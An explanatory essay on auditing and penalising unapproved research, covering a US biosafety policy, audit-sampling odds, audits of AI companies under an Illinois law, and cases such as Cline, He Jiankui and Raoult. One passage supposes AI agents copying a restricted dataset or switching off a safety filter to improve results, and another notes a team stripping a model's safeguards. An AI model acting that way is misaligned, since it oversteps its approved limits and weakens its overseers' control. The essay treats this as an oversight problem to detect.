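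The policy restricts computational research even less. A biologist may use software to design a new form of a virus without breaking the policy's ban, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. This is a sensible place for a check because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but a design can be stolen or published, and another laboratory could then make the virus without asking for federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy refers to risks from AI without banning its use in hazardous projects. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

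It is too early to know how well the audits will work. The government gave itself until 18 October to set up the review body, and agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that projects the agency had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it set its own requirements. NIH does not appear to have published those requirements by early December. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their review panels.

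### What a random audit can catch

Suppose researchers file a large number of negative attestations in a year and five of them are false. If auditors draw 25% at random, they have a 75% chance of missing each false one. The chance that they miss all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so they have about a 76% chance of drawing at least one.

Drawing a false attestation for audit is useful only if the auditor recognises that it is false. A dishonest virologist will describe her project in harmless terms, and an auditor who reads only her proposal may believe her. If auditors draw a quarter of all attestations and recognise half of the false ones they draw, they have a 12.5% chance of catching any given false attestation. Their chance of catching at least one of five is 1 − 0.875⁵, or about 49%.

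| Share of attestations audited | Chance of catching at least one of five if auditors recognise all they draw | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 49% |
| 10% | 41% | 23% |
| 5% | 23% | 12% |

The top row is the best case because the policy allows at most 25%. An auditor who visited the laboratory and read the notebooks would recognise more false attestations than one who stayed at a desk, but could check fewer attestations. From the table, the two approaches appear roughly equal. Auditors who check 10% and recognise every false attestation do slightly worse than auditors who check 25% and recognise half.

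These percentages are the overseer's chance of catching at least one dishonest researcher. Each dishonest researcher's own risk of being caught is much smaller. It is at most 25%, or 12.5% if auditors recognise half of the dishonest work they sample. At 12.5%, a researcher would have to lie on five separate occasions before her risk reached 49%.

A year without findings would also be weak evidence that everyone had been honest. If ten attestations were false and auditors recognised half of the false ones they drew, they would have a 26% chance of finding none (0.875¹⁰).

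Auditors could do better by combining a random sample with some targeting. Suppose researchers file 1,000 negative attestations, five of which are false, and auditors can check 250. Four of the false ones are among the 200 projects in the riskiest fields. A purely random sample would include 1.25 false attestations on average. If auditors instead checked all 200 risky projects and 50 of the others at random, they would check at least four false ones. The random part is still useful because researchers may learn what auditors consider risky and describe their projects accordingly. The policy allows for something like this, since funding agencies must look through all the proposals they are considering before the review body takes its random sample.

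These odds apply only to laboratories that file an attestation. A company that pays for its own virus research and has no federal funding does not file one, so it has no chance of being audited under this policy.

### What an auditor could check at an AI company

No American rule requires AI researchers to file an attestation before they begin an experiment. But AI companies keep records that could help an auditor find unapproved research, and some of these are more detailed than any hospital's records.

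| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Experiments that match no approved project | A vague job name can hide the purpose, and small experiments barely stand out |
| Experiment logs | What the team asked a model to do and how it responded | Staff may delete logs or never keep them |
| Internal approvals | Who allowed the work, when, and on what description | The description may not match the experiment |
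| Model versions | A switch to a more capable model after approval | A team can retrain a model without changing its name |
| Staff interviews | Why the team went ahead and who else knew | Staff may fear for their jobs or rehearse their answers |

In the earlier example, a team tests a model's ability to make biological weapons without the committee approval that its company requires. An auditor who starts from the computing records might notice that the team used a large cluster of processors for a week without an approved project. The experiment logs would show questions about toxins, and the version history might show that the team had first removed the model's safeguards. In interviews, the auditor could find out whether the team had forgotten to apply or a manager had told them not to bother.

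The main weakness of auditing ethics committees is that an unapproved study has no file. Computing records can help auditors find such studies, because a company's computers normally record every job so that the company can share out expensive equipment and pay the bills. Hospitals have some equivalents, such as pharmacy stock records, but a doctor can give an injection without any machine recording it.

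This method works best for large training runs. A team can ask a finished model several thousand dangerous questions using very little computing power, and those questions may be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary ones. Researchers could also rent computers from another company, which an auditor might catch by checking invoices, or run a small model on a laptop, which an auditor would probably miss.

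AI agents make research harder to audit. A researcher can tell a group of agents to find the best way to train a model, and they may run thousands of experiments overnight. The company might have approved the project, but one agent could copy a restricted dataset or switch off a safety filter to improve its results. The work would then exceed its approved scope without any person choosing to break the rules. Interviewing the researcher would reveal little if she didn't know this had happened.

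Auditors can't rely on sampling by hand when agents run this many experiments. Suppose agents run 10,000 experiments and five of them exceed the approval. An auditor who reads a random 100 has only a 5% chance of seeing even one of the five (1 − 0.99⁵). The auditor could instead screen all 10,000 with another AI model, which would have a 97% chance of catching at least one if it recognised each breach half the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

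That result holds only if the screening model's mistakes are independent. If the model can't recognize one type of breach, it may miss all five. False alarms would also add work. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless experiments would give the auditor about 100 of them to read along with the two or three real breaches. The auditor should also be wary of using the company's own model to screen logs, particularly if the same model ran the experiments.

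Secrecy is the other main difficulty. Competitors could use an AI company's experiment logs to build better models, whereas a hospital would gain little by stealing a rival's private records. The company's tests for biological weapons risks might also contain dangerous information. It therefore has good reasons to limit what an auditor sees, but it could cite the same reasons to hide a breach. One compromise is to let auditors read sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only their notes.

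### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to the same large developers that California and New York regulate. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and that the state House passed it 110 to 0.

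Each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

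Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. Skadden and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* say it covers compliance with the Act's requirements generally, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers the section on safety frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor might not have to check whether the company had reported all its safety incidents.

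On either reading, the audit covers the developer's safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risks to include risks from developing, storing and using a model, so a company can't dismiss a danger just because it never released the model. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) adds that the framework must explain how the company handles risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the company makes sure staff follow these procedures.

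The audit could therefore catch some unapproved research. If a company's framework says that a committee must approve biological weapons tests, an auditor can check whether every such test had approval. An assessment of internal controls could also cover whether anything would have stopped a team from starting without approval, such as software that blocks certain tests until someone enters an approval number.

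But as in California, each company writes much of the standard it must meet. A company with a strict framework could therefore receive a worse audit report than a more reckless company that promised less.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied, according to DLA Piper. The public will see only a high-level summary, which the company must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the report itself, with redactions, according to Hunton. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, CBS News reported, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

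### Who is qualified to audit an AI company?

The main objection to the Illinois law is that nobody has agreed on what an AI safety audit should involve. TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Bramwell (2026) argued in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law describes a profession that does not exist. According to CBS News, Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

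An accounting firm could already check whether a committee approved each experiment on a list, much as it checks whether a manager approved each payment. Judging whether a company had properly tested a model for dangerous abilities would be much harder, and few people outside the AI companies can do it. Legislators delayed the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors another year to prepare, but that is little time to build a profession.

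Other states are trying to set standards for auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, describes two measures in that state. SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring experts and companies together to write standards. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to sell AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors. Such rules would make it harder for a company to avoid a strict audit by hiring a friendly but unqualified auditor.

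### Access and independence

Auditors can only find what a company lets them see. In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished between asking a model questions, examining its inner workings, and reading the developer's documents, data and test results. An auditor who could only ask the finished model questions might discover that it could explain how to make a toxin, but would need the documents to learn that a team had tested this ability without permission. The Illinois Act has rules on auditors' access to unredacted materials, so what the company redacts for the public need not limit what the auditor reads.

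In the 2025 paper *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues examined outside reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. They thought these reviews could improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warned of security risks, extra costs and damage to the company's reputation. They suggested that practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

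In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level involves an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A yearly visit might be enough to find a team that forgot to apply for approval, but finding an experiment that managers had deliberately hidden would require something closer to the highest level, including records that the managers could not alter.

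An auditor's independence is harder to secure than its access, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Crowell reports that the Illinois law bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. This rules out an auditor who owns shares in the company, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors will protect their reputations, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. But the example also shows that this incentive can fail, because Andersen had a valuable reputation to lose and approved the books anyway. Its collapse came too late to help Enron's investors.

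Independent ethics committees have a similar conflict of interest, because they earn fees from the organisations whose research they review. GAO reported policymakers' concerns that this could lead some committees to put reviewing more studies ahead of protecting volunteers. The FDA found breaches serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent committees, compared with 4% of its inspections overall. The difference is modest and could have other causes. But the FDA can restrict committees that it finds doing poor work. An AI auditor would have less reason to go easy on a client if a regulator occasionally repeated part of the audit and compared the results.

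## Penalties for researchers and their institutions

Most researchers who break oversight rules receive a letter and a list of problems to fix. Some lose a grant or the right to run trials, and a very small number go to prison. The table lists the main penalties roughly from mild to severe, although the order depends on who receives them, since a fine that would ruin a junior researcher might have little effect on a large company.

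| Penalty | Who usually imposes it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | A regulator such as the FDA | The researcher shows that the problem is fixed |
| Corrective action plan | OHRP or the university | The overseer accepts the changes |
| Supervision | ORI, with the university doing the checking | A set term expires |
| Suspension of a study | Ethics committee, funder or regulator | The overseer lifts it or ends the study |
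| Restriction of an institution | OHRP | OHRP lifts it, all at once or in stages |
| Loss of a grant | The funder | The researcher wins a new grant |
| Debarment | A federal department | A set term expires, usually after three years or less |
| Disqualification from drug and device trials | The FDA | The FDA reinstates the researcher, if it ever does |
| Loss of a medical licence | A professional body | A set term expires, or never |
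| Fine | A court or regulator | The offender pays |
| Prison | A criminal court | Release |

### Warnings, plans and supervision

When FDA inspectors find problems at a trial site, they give the researcher a written list, and the researcher has 15 business days to reply. A convincing reply makes a warning letter less likely. The letter carries no fine, but it can lose the site business. Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio write in *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites* that companies usually ask whether a site has received a warning letter before they hire it for a trial.

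By one count, the FDA sent 42 warning letters to researchers and trial sponsors between October 2018 and the end of 2024, while carrying out about 5,600 research inspections. Thirteen of the letters went to people who had started testing a product without first submitting the application that the FDA requires for an experimental drug. Most often, these people argued that the product was a food or supplement. Others believed that they needed only an ethics committee's approval. If they were sincere, a warning was a reasonable penalty. The FDA has since sent letters more often. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) reports 16 in fiscal 2025, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same products.

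Weinman and colleagues found that the FDA rejected corrective action plans that promised staff training without explaining how it would prevent the same mistake. When a researcher promised to give up research instead of providing a plan, the agency did not accept this because he might change his mind.

Supervision lets a researcher keep working while colleagues check the results. In March 2026, for example, the Office of Research Integrity announced three years of supervision for a researcher at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York.

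ORI made six findings of misconduct in 2024, and the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) lists the penalties that followed:

- six bans on advising the Public Health Service;
- five supervision plans;
- five requirements for certification, in which an institution vouches for the researcher's work;
- two debarments.

ORI also asked for ten papers to be retracted or corrected. Most of the researchers it found to have faked results could still apply for federal money. These penalties were all for misconduct, and OHRP publishes no similar count of penalties for individual researchers who skipped approval.

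### Losing grants and the right to run trials

A funder can end a single grant, but the researcher may still apply to other funders. Debarment cuts the researcher off from funding across the whole federal government, usually for no more than three years, though an agency can impose a longer term for serious offences. Ariel Fernandez received a 15-year debarment in March 2026, after his challenge to the Office of Research Integrity before an administrative law judge failed in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Bans Rice University Prof for 15 Years Over Research Fraud*.

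The FDA can disqualify a researcher who repeatedly or deliberately breaks its rules or submits false information to it. A disqualified researcher can no longer receive experimental drugs or devices, or run any trial meant to support an application to the agency. FDA's *Clinical Investigator Administrative Actions* (2022) explains that the agency also reviews the data the researcher has already produced. The FDA can withdraw a product's approval if it depended on unreliable data. Companies that relied on the researcher may therefore lose more than the researcher does, so they have good reason to check whom they hire.

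A researcher disqualified from drug trials could still run trials of medical devices until the FDA changed its rules (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Announces Additional Restrictions on Disqualified Clinical Investigators*).

The FDA names disqualified researchers in a public database, but its yearly inspection figures do not include a count of them. Disqualification appears to be rare. According to FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, only 15 of the 609 inspections of clinical researchers that the agency classified that year called for official action, which may not lead to disqualification.

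The same figures show much worse results for "sponsor-investigators", researchers who run their own trials without a company sponsor. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the FDA called for official action after 12 of 52 inspections of this group (23%), compared with 43 of 2,775 inspections of other clinical researchers (1.5%). The FDA may inspect sponsor-investigators more often when it already suspects a problem, which would exaggerate the gap. The gap may also reflect a lack of monitoring, since a company that pays for a trial normally sends its own monitors and a researcher who works alone has nobody to do this.

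### Licences, fines and prison

A doctor who loses their licence loses their income as well as their research, so this penalty can hurt more than losing a grant. AI researchers face no equivalent penalty because training a model does not require a licence.

American prosecutors have sent researchers to prison mostly for fraud. Weinman and colleagues describe a children's asthma trial in which staff fabricated data. A doctor received 63 months in prison in 2021, and the director of the trial site received 30 months.

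Prison for unapproved research itself is rarer. In one American case, the company Synthes and its subsidiary Norian had surgeons test a bone cement in patients' spines without the FDA's permission. Three patients died during surgery. The companies paid about $23 million, and in 2011 a federal judge sent four Synthes executives to prison for five to nine months. Prosecutors could charge the executives because American food and drug law holds senior managers responsible for violations they had the authority to prevent.

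A Paris court sentenced the pharmacist Jean-Bernard Fourtillan to four years in prison on 1 October 2026. In 2018 and 2019, he had tested skin patches without authorisation on almost 400 people at an abbey near Poitiers, claiming that the patches could treat Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. According to Social Mag's *Ce professeur de 82 ans menait des essais cliniques secrets* (2026), the court convicted him of unauthorised research, practising medicine and pharmacy illegally, fraud and breach of trust. It also banned him permanently from working in health care. His colleague Henri Joyeux received a one-year suspended sentence and a €10,000 fine.

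The sentence came seven years after health authorities shut down the clinical trial in 2019. Fourtillan did not attend court, and the judges issued a warrant for his arrest. When the court case opened, Daumas reported in *Essai clinique sauvage* that most of his former patients still believed in him and that only five participants had joined the case as civil parties. An overseer might have had to wait a long time for volunteers to complain about this study.

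### Martin Cline's gene transfer

Martin Cline, a senior blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by giving patients working genes. He would remove some of a patient's bone marrow, expose the cells to copies of the working gene and return them to the body. He applied to UCLA's ethics committee in 1979 to try this on patients with sickle cell disease.

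In July 1980, Cline treated two young women with a related disease, beta thalassaemia, in Jerusalem and Naples before UCLA's committee had decided on his application, which it rejected the same month. The Jerusalem hospital had approved a treatment on the understanding that Cline would not use recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources), but he used it anyway. The treatments do not appear to have helped or harmed either patient.

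The Los Angeles Times revealed the experiments in October 1980. Cline had gone abroad to do them, but he held NIH grants, and the NIH investigated. In May 1981 it concluded that he had broken federal rules on human subjects and recombinant DNA. For three years, he had to attach the investigators' report to every application for NIH money. He had lost two grants by the end of 1981, and in 1982 he lost an appeal over one of them. He had also resigned as head of his division, but he kept his professorship.

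The NIH took about seven months to make its findings and roughly six more to take away the grants. Cline continued laboratory research but is not known to have tried gene transfer in people again. The first gene therapy trial with federal approval began in 1990. The penalties probably encouraged other researchers to wait for permission, but the technique was also so far from ready in 1980 that few of them could have expected to succeed.

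Cline's case is good evidence that losing grants can restrain a scientist who depends on them, because he needed the NIH's money for nearly all his other work. A researcher with a wealthy private backer could have ignored the NIH's decision.

### He Jiankui's edited embryos

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. The first two, twin girls, were born in 2018. China's 2003 rules on assisted reproduction banned genetic manipulation of embryos for this purpose, so no ethics committee could properly have approved the work.

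Investigators from Guangdong province later found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics certificate. He had also arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of volunteers with HIV, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans, but none made them public. The work came to light on 25 November 2018, when MIT Technology Review reported on documents in a Chinese clinical trial register. He then announced the births in online videos.

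Chinese authorities ordered him to stop within days, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that all three had pleaded guilty and that the court had heard the case in private to protect the people involved. The health authorities also banned him for life from work in assisted reproduction.

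The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence because China's 2003 rules did not make embryo editing a crime. Prosecutors would have had a much harder case if he had been a licensed doctor. China closed this gap by amending its criminal law, effective 1 March 2021. Implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a person or animal now carries up to three years in prison in serious cases, and three to seven years in especially serious ones.

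The penalties came quickly compared with similar cases, with a prison sentence 13 months after the first report, but they came too late to protect the children. A third child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy that had already begun when the story broke.

He could not do research until he was released from prison in April 2022. He then set up a new laboratory, and in 2023 he publicly proposed editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease, starting with mice and human embryos that could not develop into babies. He said he would not implant any embryos, and he appears to have accepted this legal limit, since no further births have come to light.

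### Didier Raoult's institute in Marseille

Didier Raoult, a French microbiologist, became famous in 2020 for promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. He had founded and then directed the IHU Méditerranée Infection, an infectious disease institute that houses departments of Marseille's public hospitals. Volunteers who met on Twitter, including one of his daughters, examined his hydroxychloroquine studies and publicised their flaws. Watson's *«Je suis sciée de l'arbre généalogique»* describes the online harassment they faced for it.

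The official case over unapproved research began when whistleblowers contacted ANSM, France's medicines agency. ANSM inspected the IHU Méditerranée Infection institute in November 2021 and published its findings in April 2022. According to ANSM's *Inspection à l'IHU-Méditerranée Infection et à l'AP-HM* (2022), researchers had run studies without the required approval from an ethics committee. The institute had also given the agency a falsified document about an opinion from its internal ethics committee. Some of the work dated from the early 2010s. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that researchers had taken rectal samples from children with gastroenteritis, and that parental consent was missing for dozens of them.

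ANSM referred the case to the public prosecutor. In June 2022 it suspended a study of bacteria that medical students picked up while training abroad. ANSM announced that it had also ordered the institute and the hospitals to have an outside organisation retrain their staff, and barred the institute from starting new projects without the required approvals.

Inspectors returned in March 2023 and found the changes acceptable in principle. Less than two weeks after they left, researchers from the institute posted a paper about 30,423 Covid-19 patients, many of whom had taken hydroxychloroquine with an antibiotic. They called it a retrospective study, meaning one that only looks back at ordinary medical care. ANSM concluded that it was research on people and had needed approval from both an ethics committee and the agency before it started.

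The patients had been treated earlier in the pandemic, so the paper did not prove that anyone had begun an unapproved trial after the 2022 orders. But ANSM took it as a sign that the institute's researchers still did not fully accept the rules. The agency went back to the prosecutor in June 2023. That October, it let research on people resume, provided that the institute and the hospitals reported on their projects every three months for a year.

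ANSM lifted this last order in April 2025. Its *Levée d'injonction* (2025) states that the reports covered 78 studies and that the hospitals had correctly classified the ones they were responsible for. This is encouraging, but only two of the 78 counted as research on people under the French law at issue, so the institute was doing very little of the kind of work that had caused the trouble. ANSM also relied on what the institute and the hospitals reported.

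Raoult's own punishment came from the medical profession. A regional disciplinary chamber reprimanded him in December 2021. The national medical council appealed because it considered this too lenient, and he was banned from practising medicine for two years from 1 February 2025, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The ban was mainly for promoting hydroxychloroquine without reliable evidence and was not a penalty for skipping ethics approval. It is unlikely to have stopped any research, because it came nearly five years after he began promoting the drug and more than two years after he had retired from the institute.

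Other proceedings have moved slowly. In December 2023, three of Raoult's colleagues were referred to a disciplinary body over the study of 30,423 patients, Gomet' reported. According to La Santé Publique's *IHU de Marseille* (2026), a judicial investigation into Raoult and the institute opened in 2023. It does not appear to have led to a trial by early December 2026. Raoult's ban expires at the end of January 2027. In a documentary released in September 2026, he says he has nothing to regret.

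La Santé Publique reported that a study by outside researchers, published in August 2026, identified ethical or legal concerns in 853 of about 2,700 publications by Raoult and the institute between 1994 and 2024. Of the 853, 343 mentioned no local approval. A paper can omit an approval that existed. The institute's new director also replied that some of the samples, such as stools, did not need one, and that nobody had found an ethical breach since the institute's reforms. But even if most of the 853 papers have an innocent explanation, ANSM acted on only a small part of what deserved checking.

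The orders and inspections seem to have changed research at the institute more than the professional ban did. Raoult's retirement may also have helped, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the orders and inspections.

### Should a whole institution pay for one researcher?

A restriction on an institution can delay uninvolved researchers for a year or more. In Marseille, research on people stopped in September 2022 and could not resume until October 2023, according to Gomet'. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, OHRP's restriction lasted more than 18 months. A doctoral student with three years of funding could lose half of it waiting to recruit volunteers. If a study stops halfway, its volunteers may also have taken risks without producing a useful result.

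The best argument for penalizing institutions is that managers, not individual researchers, decide how much to spend on monitoring and whether a famous professor can ignore the ethics committee. If only the professor is penalized, his managers can benefit from the grants and publicity he brings and blame him when something goes wrong. Raoult ran his own institute, so punishing him alone would have left in place the staff and procedures that allowed the studies.

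If one person's breach can halt all of an institution's research, colleagues have more reason to speak up, but the threat can also make them keep quiet. A junior researcher who reports a missing approval might put 400 other studies at risk, including her own, and her managers may prefer to deal with the problem privately. Collective penalties are therefore most useful when the institution ignored or hid the breach. If managers found it and reported it promptly, halting all their research would discourage other institutions from looking for breaches.

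Regulators can limit the harm that penalties cause. The Office for Human Research Protections can let enrolled volunteers continue, restrict only some studies, or let research restart in stages with extra monitoring. When the FDA stops the use of an experimental product at a disqualified researcher's site, it may let a patient keep using the product if stopping could threaten the patient's life.

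A short restriction can also work. In 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. OHRP halted nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people but began to let it restart within days, once the university agreed to a plan. The halt forced senior managers to act at once, and it harmed patients and other researchers far less than a year's delay would have. But an institution may promise whatever it takes to reopen, so OHRP would need enough staff to check later whether it kept its promises.

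Fining a company raises a similar problem, because the money comes from shareholders and the managers who ordered the research may pay none of it. The Synthes prosecution avoided this by punishing the managers personally as well as the company.

### How an accused researcher can respond

The FDA's disqualification procedure gives researchers fairly strong protection. Suppose the agency accuses a doctor of enrolling patients in a drug trial before an ethics committee had approved it. The FDA first sends the doctor a notice describing the alleged violations. The doctor can respond with an explanation in writing or at an informal meeting, and may bring a lawyer. If the FDA accepts the explanation, the case ends.

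A clinical investigator facing disqualification by the FDA can also settle. He may either accept disqualification or continue with restrictions, such as having someone acceptable to both sides oversee his trials. FDA's *Clinical Investigators* describes the second option as suitable when a lesser penalty would be enough to protect the public.

If the FDA rejects a researcher's explanation and he does not settle, it offers him a hearing. To get one, he must do more than issue a general denial. He must show that the two sides disagree about an important fact, such as whether he changed patients' records to correct mistakes or to hide them. At the hearing, each side presents its evidence and can question the other's witnesses, but the rules of evidence used in court do not apply. The presiding officer writes a report, and the FDA's commissioner or a delegate makes the final decision. According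 to FDA records, some researchers who asked for a hearing kept their right to run trials.

But the doctor's reputation may suffer long before then. The FDA publishes its first notice online and sends copies to the ethics committee and the trial's sponsor. Weinman and colleagues warn that the proceedings can make companies reluctant to hire a researcher even if he wins. Publishing the accusation early does help protect patients in his other trials. The FDA could reduce the unfairness by giving an acquittal as much publicity as the accusation.

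Researchers have less protection when the formal target is their institution. In OHRP's cases, for example, they have no right to ask for reconsideration. The French regulator ANSM was more open in the Marseille case. It sent its preliminary findings to the institute and the hospitals, considered their replies before imposing orders, and published the correspondence. This still gave the institutions, but not each researcher, a chance to answer.

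An appeal can also lead to a harsher penalty. Raoult's reprimand became a two-year ban after the French medical council appealed. Letting both sides appeal seems fair, since a first decision can be too lenient as well as too harsh.

Protections like these take time, but they don't fully explain the delays in the FDA's own form of debarment, which bars people from parts of the drug industry, typically after a criminal conviction. GAO (2009) found that more than half of these proceedings had taken four years or longer, and blamed weak internal controls and competing priorities, among other causes.

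Regulators can avoid much of the conflict between speed and fairness by separating urgent protection from punishment. If a trial endangers public health, the FDA can end permission for it immediately and offer the sponsor a hearing afterwards. An overseer can justify a temporary halt with fairly limited evidence, because the study can restart if the suspicion proves wrong. Ending someone's career requires much stronger evidence, which the overseer has time to collect once the study has stopped.

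## What happens to the results of unapproved research

After an unapproved study has taken place, an overseer can sometimes take away what the researcher gained from it. An academic usually gains a publication, and a company may gain a product or a trained model. Losing these can hurt more than a warning letter, and the threat of losing them also deters people who have no grant or licence to lose.

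A journal can refuse to publish an unapproved study, or retract it after publication by marking it as withdrawn. A regulator can refuse to count the results as evidence for a product, as the FDA can when no ethics committee reviewed a trial. An authority can order the researcher to destroy the data. It can also order model deletion, the destruction of any AI model built with unlawfully obtained data or by unlawful means.

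Suppose a psychologist finishes an unapproved study of AI companions, writes a paper, and uses the volunteers' conversations to train a better chatbot. A journal could reject the paper, and her university could make her erase the conversations, but she would keep the chatbot unless someone ordered her to delete it too.

Destroying data can also hurt the people the rules protect. Investigators may need the data as evidence, and volunteers may need a record of what happened to them. For example, doctors caring for the children whose genes He Jiankui edited need to know exactly what he did.

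### Does suppressing results deter anyone?

Supporters of suppressing the results of unapproved research argue that publication rewards the researcher, that removing this reward deters others, and that anyone who uses the results becomes complicit in the wrongdoing.

Academics need papers to win jobs and grants, but publication matters much less to a company that keeps its results secret and uses them to build a product. An overseer would have to take away the company's product or model instead of blocking publication.

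Newson and Lipworth (2015), in *Why should ethics approval be required prior to publication of health promotion research?*, argue that refusing to publish unapproved research deters it. Their example is a promising health programme in a disadvantaged community. The participants had consented and nobody seemed to have been harmed, but the researchers had not sought approval because they didn't think it was "the type of thing that needed it". Critics say that rejecting such a paper only spares the journal from complicity, because the research is already over. Newson and Lipworth reply that researchers who expect a rejection will seek approval next time, and that nobody in a well-resourced country can claim not to have known about the rule.

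Newson and Lipworth's argument is theoretical, and it is most convincing for researchers who want to publish in a reputable journal. Those who are happy to post a paper online have less to fear from rejection. The threat of rejection also does little to prevent honest mistakes, since someone who sincerely believes that a project is exempt won't expect it. To allow for some of these cases, Newson and Lipworth would let editors consider a project to improve a local service if its leaders had paid attention to ethics and could explain why they had neither sought approval nor expected to publish. They also think it unreasonable to penalise researchers whose committee declined to review the work.

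Suppressing results can waste what the participants contributed. If a sound result stays hidden, another team may repeat the study and expose new volunteers to the same risks. This objection is strong when people knowingly took part, as in the health programme, but weaker when researchers deceived them. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment never agreed to contribute anything, so the team's decision not to publish could hardly have gone against their wishes.

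The results of unapproved research may also protect people. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, considered a study of patients with a rare disease. A national policy had raised the laboratory threshold that patients had to meet before doctors could give them a more toxic but more effective drug. Researchers compared patients treated before and after the change and concluded that the new threshold was probably too high, which put patients at risk of failed treatment and death. They had not obtained consent or ethics approval because they saw the work as an internal check on the quality of care. But their group of patients was the largest anyone had analysed since the treatment began in 1939.

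COPE's members generally favoured publishing the paper with an editorial explaining the problem. The journal accepted it on those terms after the authors obtained retrospective permission from the government. This seems the right decision, because the researchers had only analysed records of routine care, and hiding the result could have led to deaths. Making the same exception for a risky experiment would give researchers a reason to skip approval and hope that a useful enough result would excuse them.

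### Does using the results make someone complicit?

When philosophers and doctors debate whether using the results of unethical research makes someone complicit in it, they mostly discuss the Nazi experiments at Dachau, where doctors immersed prisoners in freezing water. In 1988 Robert Pozos, an American hypothermia expert, asked the bioethicist Arthur Caplan whether he could use the results. According to The Irish Times' *Is it acceptable to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, Pozos thought they could help doctors revive people rescued from icy water, but the New England Journal of Medicine refused his proposal to publish them openly. Other scientists had been citing the data since the 1950s without saying where it came from.

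Post (1991), in *The echo of Nuremberg*, argued against using data from Nazi experiments on the basis of Holocaust victims' rights. The publication of such data had deeply offended many survivors. The bioethicist Lynn Gillam argued in The Conversation that using the data for a good purpose might be acceptable if society has broadly met its obligations to the victims and the user is open about the source and condemns it. She listed these obligations as recognition, punishment of the perpetrators, compensation and remembrance. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, pointed out that immorally acquired information is already part of medical knowledge. He therefore wanted teachers to explain its history and authors to cite it carefully.

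A reader who uses a result didn't carry out the experiment and can't cause it after the fact. Using the result might still be wrong if it encourages future abuses, but that objection is about deterrence. Treating the result like any other might also insult the victims. Gillam's conditions largely address this concern, although some survivors would reasonably feel that acknowledging the abuse in a footnote is not enough.

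The American Medical Association permits doctors to use findings from unethical experiments only in rare cases, when rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other such data exists, and people would certainly die without the knowledge. Authors must also disclose the source, describe the experiments as unethical and give compelling reasons for using the results. The Dachau data probably fails the validity requirement, since the surgeon Robert Berger concluded in 1990 that the experiments were too flawed to advance science or save lives.

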